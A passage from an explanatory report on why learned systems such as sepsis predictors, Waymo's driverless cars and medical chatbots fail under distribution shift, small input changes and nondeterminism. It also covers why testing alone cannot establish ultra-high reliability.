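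Distribution shift may explain why the model did so much worse in Michigan than Epic had reported, because hospitals differ in their patients and in what staff record and when. Random seeds can't explain the gap, because the model was fixed. Other outside studies of the model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that range may come from how the studies scored the model. It keeps updating each patient's risk, and researchers can score every prediction or only each patient's highest, which may give different results. An AUC can't show whether a model relied on shortcuts.

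Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The lowest is close to the best figure Epic reported for the first version. The researchers still found large differences between institutions and a heavy burden of alerts, most of them false. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

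A better AUC doesn't remove the false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. It will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Many engineers would reply that these problems come from small or narrow datasets, and that with enough varied data, the training set would include images from the new camera and harmless moles with ink marks. D'Amour and colleagues' results give this reply considerable support. Besides ResNet-50, the team tested BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

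| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Varied settings and positions (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT did far better on every stress test, with much larger gains than on ordinary pictures. But the spread between copies did not consistently shrink, falling for pixelated pictures and rising for altered contrast and ObjectNet. The BiT figures may understate the spread, because all 30 copies started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the last stage of training. Since BiT was both larger and trained on more data, the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data.

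Much larger models have appeared since 2020, and the evidence from use is mostly encouraging, including Google's eye-screening results in India and Waymo's crash record. But models still use shortcuts. When Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical test questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*, leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, still often chose the right answer. The models must have been using something other than the image, such as clues in the wording or familiarity with similar questions. More data can even help a model find such clues.

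Rare conditions are the hardest part for the reply to answer. Suppose that one freeway scene in 100,000 contains a lane closure with some odd layout. A model that gets every one of these wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of average accuracy, a hundredth of the standard deviation between identical copies of ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures. Doubling the data doubles the number of odd closures in the training set but leaves their share of the score the same. Engineers can collect such scenes on purpose and give them extra weight, which is often effective, but they have to think of the condition first. (Showing that a car handles it safely is a separate problem, and may take an enormous test mileage.)

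Ordinary conditions can also combine in rare ways. In one case that led to a recall, a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A training set could contain thousands of examples of officers directing traffic but very few in which the officer is hidden from view just after giving directions.

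### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

By 2026, Waymo was one of the most experienced operators of driverless cars in the world, but its cars still drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

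Waymo described the defect as wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. It left blank the form's separate field for the cause. A failure to recognise the zone could come from distribution shift or underspecification, but Waymo mentioned neither. Wrong priorities could come from learned software or from written rules like those in Uber's car in Tempe.

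By June 29, all 3,871 affected cars had new software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when one seemed likely. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance, without relying on the cars' cameras to recognise them.

The problem returned in the autumn, and on November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Starting November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, as *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall on November 19. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The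 Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It attributed them to "unusual circumstances" and was still developing a remedy, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That phrase doesn't identify a technical cause, and the explanation in the June recall may not apply to the November one. The later recall also covers a newer generation of the driving system, so the incidents don't prove that the June software failed. Eleven incidents also don't give a failure rate without a count of the construction zones the cars handled correctly.

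Still, Waymo must have known about the hazard by then. It had a clear requirement to stay out of closed lanes, at least 13 recorded failures to learn from, and three months between its software update and the first new incident. Something similar may have happened with school buses. The regulator is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

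Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a fix for how they handle closed lanes. Narrowing the operating conditions this way works immediately and needs no training data, but it also prevents the freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely.

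## Small input changes and differences between runs

Even with its parameters fixed, a trained model can give different outputs for nearly identical inputs (sensitivity) and for the same input on different runs (run-to-run variation).

Researchers who run each version of an input only once can mistake random differences between runs for sensitivity to small input changes. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient the right advice in 70 percent of runs. A researcher rewords the patient's message, runs each version once and compares the answers. Even if the rewording has no effect, one answer will be right and the other wrong 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to hold the randomness fixed or run each version many times.

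### Decision boundaries in many dimensions

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. A grey-scale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, one for the brightness of each pixel. The point can be far from the boundary in almost every direction and very close to it in a few.

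Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports "bus" if the total is above zero. Suppose that a certain picture scores 0.3. Changing a pixel by one of its 256 shades alters its brightness by about 0.004, which nobody would notice. But if every pixel with a positive weight gets one shade darker and every pixel with a negative weight gets one shade lighter, the total falls by

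10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.4

and the classifier no longer reports a bus. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the total by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.004, a hundred times less.

Deliberate attacks on real networks exploit the same effect by finding many invisible changes to the input whose effects add up. The altered school bus image that a network labeled "ostrich" proves that such inputs exist, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary camera noise will produce one.

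Rueß and Burton's ε-resilience, which other researchers call local robustness, measures this as the distance ε within which no change to the input alters the output. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the bus classifier is robust for this picture up to ε = 0.3 / (10,000 × 0.01) = 0.003, which is less than one shade. Proving such a figure for a large network is much harder.

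A classifier that uses both labels cannot be robust at every input, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between them. That is acceptable if the picture is ambiguous. A bigger limitation is that the definition of robustness needs a measure of distance between inputs, and the obvious measures don't match what matters for safety. Fog changes thousands of pixels a lot without moving the car ahead. If a patient adds a few words about a numb arm, the input changes only slightly, but the advice should change.

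### Weather, typing errors and rewording

Accidental changes can also cause failures. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small network that steered a real Volkswagen Passat directly from camera pictures. It completed all three runs along a 450-metre street in ordinary conditions, but only one of 12 runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. After the researchers retrained it with artificially altered pictures, it completed all 12, even though the alterations didn't look much like real rain or mud. Training and testing took place on the same street, and commercial driving systems are far larger, so neither result is much evidence of how a robotaxi would perform.

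An average can hide this kind of sensitivity. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. Across 1,996 recorded scenes, simulated dense fog raised its average error only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. Yet in 47 percent of the scenes, the fog shifted the predicted path by more than 5 metres on a measure that combines the shifts at all 64 points along it. A shift of about 0.6 metres at every point would give 5 metres on this measure. Presumably some shifts brought the path closer to the correct one and others took it further away.

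With text, the effect depends heavily on the kind of change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a typing error into one word in ten. When they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average score on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. Filler words such as "um" made little difference. Language models read text in pieces called tokens. A misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, and the researchers think this causes most of the loss. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a typing error in a number can make the original number impossible to recover.

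Rewording a question in plain language seems to do less harm than adding false information to it. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, found that putting health questions into everyday language lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, while adding a false health claim lowered it by 7.2.

The tone of a message affects models' accuracy more than it should. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well five older models and doctors judged whether patients could look after themselves, needed to see a clinician or needed a test. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than the doctors. When the researchers made the messages more emotional and colloquial, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

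Rewriting a message might accidentally change the medical facts, so they also looked at only the cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. The models already tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting often strengthened this tendency. Recommending unnecessary care is usually less dangerous than under-triage (advising less urgent care than the patient needs), but the effect of rewriting could mean that two people who send similar messages get opposite advice.

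### Sampling and temperature

Run-to-run variation in chatbots comes mainly from sampling. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, which developers set. Suppose that after "You should see a doctor", the model gives "today" a score of 2 and "tomorrow" a score of 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. "Today" then has a 73 percent chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

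Engineers can also make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, but the model remains sensitive to changes in its input. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the seed and added dense fog, the driving model's written explanation of its plan still changed in 34 percent of scenes. This may be partly because a slight shift in the probabilities can make the same random number select a different word.

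### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Even with the randomness gone, the same question often gets different answers, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

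A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. To run fast, the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the order of the additions behind one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The tokens' scores then differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

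In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the input to Llama-3.1-8B until two tokens had nearly equal scores, then varied it over a grid in steps of 0.0000000001. Neighbouring points on the grid produced different tokens about 16 percent of the time, in a speckled pattern with no smooth boundary. On ordinary prompts, however, most changes of this size had no effect on the model's final internal state.

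The best-known demonstration of the batch effect is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both were correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so a count of distinct texts is a poor measure of how many differences matter.

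The researchers then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26, though the company had made little effort to optimise it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running language models has begun to adopt such fixes, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still warns that a prompt can get different text alone and in a batch.

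### Ten answers to the same patient

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, measured how much variation matters for medical advice. They used 45 descriptions of real symptoms from people who had asked online whether to seek care. Each model chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care (waiting at home) ten times per case, at a temperature of 1. The published paper covers 22 ChatGPT models and 9,900 answers, up from 16 models and 7,200 answers in the 2025 preprint, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*. The most accurate model, o1-mini, matched two doctors' verdict 74 percent of the time (78 percent in the preprint). Newer models were no more accurate overall.

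Models differed widely in how much their advice varied between runs. For 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others. The much older gpt-3.5-turbo did so for only five, largely because it got 22 cases wrong every time.

The researchers also tried combining the ten answers. Taking the most common one barely changed average accuracy (−0.2 percentage points). Voting helps when errors scatter around the right answer, but in most of these errors the models sent people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home. If a model correctly recommends self-care in only 30 percent of runs, the most common answer will usually be wrong. Taking the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by 4 points, and taking the most urgent lowered it by 6.

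Following the least urgent answer is dangerous. If a model misses a heart attack in 10 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten runs misses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The study included only two emergencies, too few to measure this risk well, and Kopka and colleagues advise users not to try the rule themselves.

### How small differences grow

When an output affects the next input, a small difference can grow. A driverless car that steers slightly to the left gets its next picture from slightly further left. Suppose a disturbance pushes the car 2 cm to the left at every step. If the steering also corrects 20 percent of the error each time, the car settles 10 cm off course. If the network responds badly to off-centre pictures and increases the error by 5 percent each time, the car is more than 4 metres off course after 50 steps. A test on recorded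 pictures from the middle of the lane would show the same 2 cm error in both cases.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' results fit this account. They applied the same disturbances to recorded pictures and to the moving car, and none of the five that most affected the steering commands on recordings was among the five that caused most failures on the road. One filter, which kept fine detail and removed broad areas of light and shade, barely affected the recorded results but led to a collision 96 percent of the way along the route. Simulated raindrops had a much larger effect on the recordings, and the car completed the route even at the strongest setting. Feedback can therefore correct errors as well as magnify them. (Real raindrops stopped the same network in all three runs, on a longer route, so simulated rain was a poor guide too.)

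In a long conversation, everything the chatbot has written becomes part of its next input. If its first reply happens to mention heartburn, the patient may answer with details about meals, and the next reply will build on those. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied a similar process in 60,000 runs of AI agents repairing software. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions. In one set-up, an agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt on average, but only 15.5 percent five times out of five. Runs still differed when the temperature was set to zero, and one agent's score ranged from 18.2 to 21.4 percent.

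### What repeatability is good for

A model that answers consistently can still be wrong. In Kopka and colleagues' study, gpt-4.5-preview was either right in all ten runs of a case or wrong in all ten. It never recommended self-care, so it was wrong in every run of all 13 self-care cases. Anyone who had seen these results could predict that error, but a patient asking once could not tell that the model would have advised seeing a doctor for any symptoms.

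Removing the randomness can even make the system more sensitive to small changes in wording. Suppose one wording of a patient's message gives "today" a 51 percent chance and "tomorrow" 49 percent, and another wording reverses those odds. At a temperature of 1, patients get almost the same mixture of advice whichever wording they use. At temperature zero, the first wording always produces "today" and the second always produces "tomorrow".

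Repeatability is valuable mainly after something has gone wrong. An engineer who can reproduce a failure exactly can change one thing at a time and see what removes it. If the failure appears only in some runs, it is hard to tell whether a change has fixed it. A fault that occurs in one run in 100 has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 20 runs, even if the engineer has fixed nothing. To reproduce a chatbot's answer, investigators need the whole conversation, the exact model version, the settings and the seed. Unless the software gives the same result for every batch size, they also need to know how the server batched the request with other people's, which the company may not have recorded.

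Variation between runs is useful during testing because different answers to the same question show developers that the model is close to a tie between possible answers. A single run at temperature zero doesn't show this. Developers can detect near-ties and still reproduce each answer by testing every case with ten recorded random seeds, on software that adds numbers in a fixed order.

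## How much test evidence a safety claim needs

A fault that occurs in one run in 100 will probably not appear in 20 runs. The same arithmetic determines how much testing a safety claim needs. If a system has probability p of failing each independent trial, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial can be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a conversation with a patient.

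Suppose a company wants to show that its system's failure rate is below p, and it sees no failures in n trials. That is good evidence only if a system with a failure rate of p would have been unlikely to do so well. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5 percent or less, which statisticians call 95 percent confidence. The company therefore needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

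Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n has to be about 3/p. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the company needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

### Aircraft, cars and medical emergencies

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take about 340 years.

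*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

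A single death raises the required distance from 3/p (275 million miles) to about 4.7/p (435 million miles). Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the original test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of having none.

Finer comparisons take far longer. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below that of human drivers, researchers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the hundred cars 500 years.

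The formula also shows that a small test can support only a weak claim. Kopka and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's medical advice included two emergencies. A model that handled both correctly could still be missing up to 78 percent of emergencies, because a model that gets only 22 percent right has a 5 percent chance of getting both right. Asking about the same two patients ten times each doesn't solve this, because the extra answers give little information about how the model would handle other patients.

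### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about safety-critical software. They were Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The argument has four premises:

- Some systems must fail extremely rarely.
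- The tests resemble real use, so that each kind of situation is as common in the tests as it will be later.
- The trials are independent of one another.
- The system does not change.

Under these assumptions, the formula gives the number of trials needed. For very low failure rates, that is more trials than anyone can run, so testing alone cannot establish the claim.

If the assumption of realistic tests, independent trials or an unchanging system is false, the same test usually supports a weaker claim. Butler and Finelli point out, for example, that measuring a failure rate that varies over time would take even more testing. A company that can't test enough to support its claim has to accept a higher failure rate or provide evidence other than tests.

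Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. If someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. A 50 percent chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

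Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. They wrote that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are correct.

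### The premises applied to learned components

The need for extremely low failure rates is clearest for aircraft. At an average of 30 mph, the US death rate is about one per 3 million hours of driving, so showing that a car matches it takes roughly 9 million hours, instead of the 3 billion needed for aircraft. But matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the target might be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

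When a medical chatbot has many users, even a very low rate of fatal errors can cause many deaths. About 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. If one in a million of them received advice that led to a death, about 300 people would die each week. Ruling out that rate would take about 3 million test conversations without a fatal error, and someone would have to judge each conversation correctly.

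Tests of a learned component often differ from real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another environment. The accuracy that Epic reported for its sepsis model, for example, didn't carry over to the Michigan hospitals that tested it. Random sampling is also hard. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers need an accurate description of how often each situation occurs in use and have to draw their tests from it at random. Driving around a city for a long time doesn't meet this requirement if customers will want to go to different places than the test drivers did.

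Trials that repeat the same situation are not independent. Suppose a car drives 30 routes 100 times each without a failure, and it either always or never fails on a given route. The company has effectively run 30 trials, so it can claim only a failure rate below about one in ten for new routes, whereas 3,000 independent trips would support a claim of below one in 1,000. The same problem affects counts of failures. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on May 18 may represent seven failures or one failure repeated seven times.

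Frequent software updates are probably the biggest difficulty. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles with one version. If it updated the software every six weeks, each version would cover about 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would show only that the version's death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

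Discarding all earlier test evidence after each update is too strict, because most of a car's behaviour usually stays the same. But Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that engineers can rule out a new fault by observation only if they run the changed software for a long time. For some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to make things worse as better. Neural networks pose a further problem, because two networks can match on standard tests and still behave differently elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

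A company can't avoid the problem by not updating its software. The National Academies consider continual retraining necessary for systems that operate in open worlds such as public roads. An old version has more test evidence behind it, but that evidence becomes less relevant as conditions change. Updating is probably still the right policy. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

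### Rare situations that add up

How much a repair helps depends on how the remaining risk is distributed. The distribution has a heavy tail if much of the risk comes from an extremely large number of situations that are each very rare.

Two hypothetical cars each have one serious failure per million miles. The first fails in 10 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. The second fails in 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. Engineers drive each car for 30 million miles and permanently fix every kind of failure they see.

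| | Car with 10 kinds of failure | Car with 10,000 kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds found and fixed, on average | 9.5 | 30 |
| Reduction in failure rate | 95% | 0.3% |
| Miles per failure afterwards | 20 million | 1 million |

The engineers working on the car with 10,000 kinds of fault have fixed three times as many but barely reduced its failure rate. They could see this in their own records, because failures would keep occurring at about the same rate and nearly every one would be new.

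Ordinary software can have a tail like this. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after one repair to under 0.1 percent after six. They extended the trend to the reliability an aircraft system would need and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, with the last one alone taking about 340,000 years to find.

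The 3/p rule still holds with a heavy tail if the system and its environment stay the same, because a random sample of miles contains rare situations in the right proportion. But a heavy tail makes the result more likely to fail when conditions change. A fleet that moves to a new city meets thousands of rare situations that its old mileage didn't include, and each may be too rare for engineers to have heard of it.

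Severity can have a heavy tail too. Suppose a fault shared by a whole fleet causes a disaster about once in 20 years and kills 100 people. That averages five deaths a year, yet there is a 61 percent chance that ten years of records will contain no such disaster, in which case a death rate estimated from them would leave out those five deaths a year.

### Learning from less serious crashes

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing produces enough data on them sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, and that 1.6 million miles without a crash would show the same for the rate of reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the better measure. Seat belts and airbags stop many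 crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. On Bishop's reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough.

Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this holds only if the cars encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers, so a million miles in sunny suburbs would not be enough.

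Bishop's argument also holds only if crashes are about as likely to cause deaths with driverless cars as with human drivers. Driverless crashes could be more deadly or less. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the person for several yards. A crash count would record one collision, started by the human driver, and omit the dragging. But only about one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 18 in the human benchmark.

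### What Waymo's record settles

Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would cover about 22 million miles a year, and Waymo now covers nearly ten times that. Waymo also compares the number of less serious crashes in its 271 million driverless miles, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
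| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another, with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Even for the three most serious crashes, the 95 percent range for the underlying average is about 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes makes sense if many of them involve a human driver running into a Waymo car, since the car in front has limited ways to avoid being hit.

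The human benchmark is debatable, but no reasonable adjustment reverses the result. Waymo increases the human injury count to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 696 crashes, and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer. The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Removing the same share of the benchmark's 58 serious crashes would leave 34, compared with Waymo's three.

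An independent study also supports Waymo's conclusion. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

So the record shows that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets in these areas, but not how often they kill people, because Waymo's most serious category combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, which covers freeways and rural roads as well as city streets, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles. If Waymo's true death rate is half the human one, showing it statistically will take more than a billion miles, or over five years at the current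 pace.

The record also doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo leaves out of the human benchmark. The crash figures are therefore consistent with the incidents with closed lanes and are no reason to dismiss them. None of the five metropolitan areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta) has long, snowy winters. Results for a single city can also be weak evidence. In an earlier release, Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of also having none.

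The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software, so they are good evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its cars, but weaker evidence about its latest version. Waymo collected them on public roads, mostly by running a taxi service, so its success doesn't change Kalra and Paddock's answer to whether a company could demonstrate safety before release. Littlewood and Strigini had allowed for this outcome in 1993. They thought engineers might well build an extremely reliable system, but would not know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

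### Confidence from before the test

Aircraft enter service without 340,000 years of testing, and the safety record of airliners suggests that this is reasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers start with good reasons to think the software has few or no faults, then use tests to strengthen that confidence.

A simplified calculation shows how this helps. Suppose engineers are 95 percent sure that a system has no dangerous fault, and have no idea how often a fault would cause a failure if there were one. They test the system for n hours and see no failures. A fault that causes frequent failures would have shown itself, and one that causes them extremely rarely probably won't matter in the next n hours either. The worst case lies in between, with a fault that has a 50 percent chance of staying hidden during the test and then a 50 percent chance of causing a failure in the next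 n hours. The chance of a failure in that time is therefore about

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 percent

An observer with no prior knowledge would have put the chance of failure at 50 percent. Over the next 10n hours, the chance is still only about 3.6 percent in the worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby use a more careful version of this reasoning to argue that n hours without failure can support confidence in another 10n.

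However, the engineers had most of that confidence before the test. Without any testing, they would have put the chance of a failure at 5 percent or less. The safety claim therefore depends heavily on whether they were justified in being 95 percent sure, and a good track record gives only modest support for that. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a 92 percent chance, provided the new project closely resembles the old ones.

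A company with justified prior confidence in a system can also start on a small scale and expand as experience accumulates, which is called bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year. A test of 10,000 hours is enough to begin, and the first year's experience then supports a larger second year. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, criticises bootstrapping when a company relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows the problem with this. Without prior knowledge, a system has an even chance of failing during each doubling of its total running time, so its chance of getting through four doublings without a failure is one in 16. Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that they do, but consider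 bootstrapping ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

### Guards around components that nobody fully understands

Engineers gain their prior confidence in conventional software by examining how it works. This validation and verification includes checking that any extra code, such as unused parts of a library, can do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently do this for learned components, whose behaviour comes from experiments on a limited set of examples. Nobody can be 95 percent sure that a vision network has no faults when it makes mistakes in its own tests.

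One proposal is to rely on the learned component as little as possible. A simpler component, called a guard, checks its behaviour during operation and intervenes when it detects danger. For example, a conventional program could brake whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below the car's stopping distance, whatever the learned software had planned. Engineers can then examine the guard thoroughly and base their safety claim mainly on it. British nuclear regulators followed a similar principle in the early 1990s. Their guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

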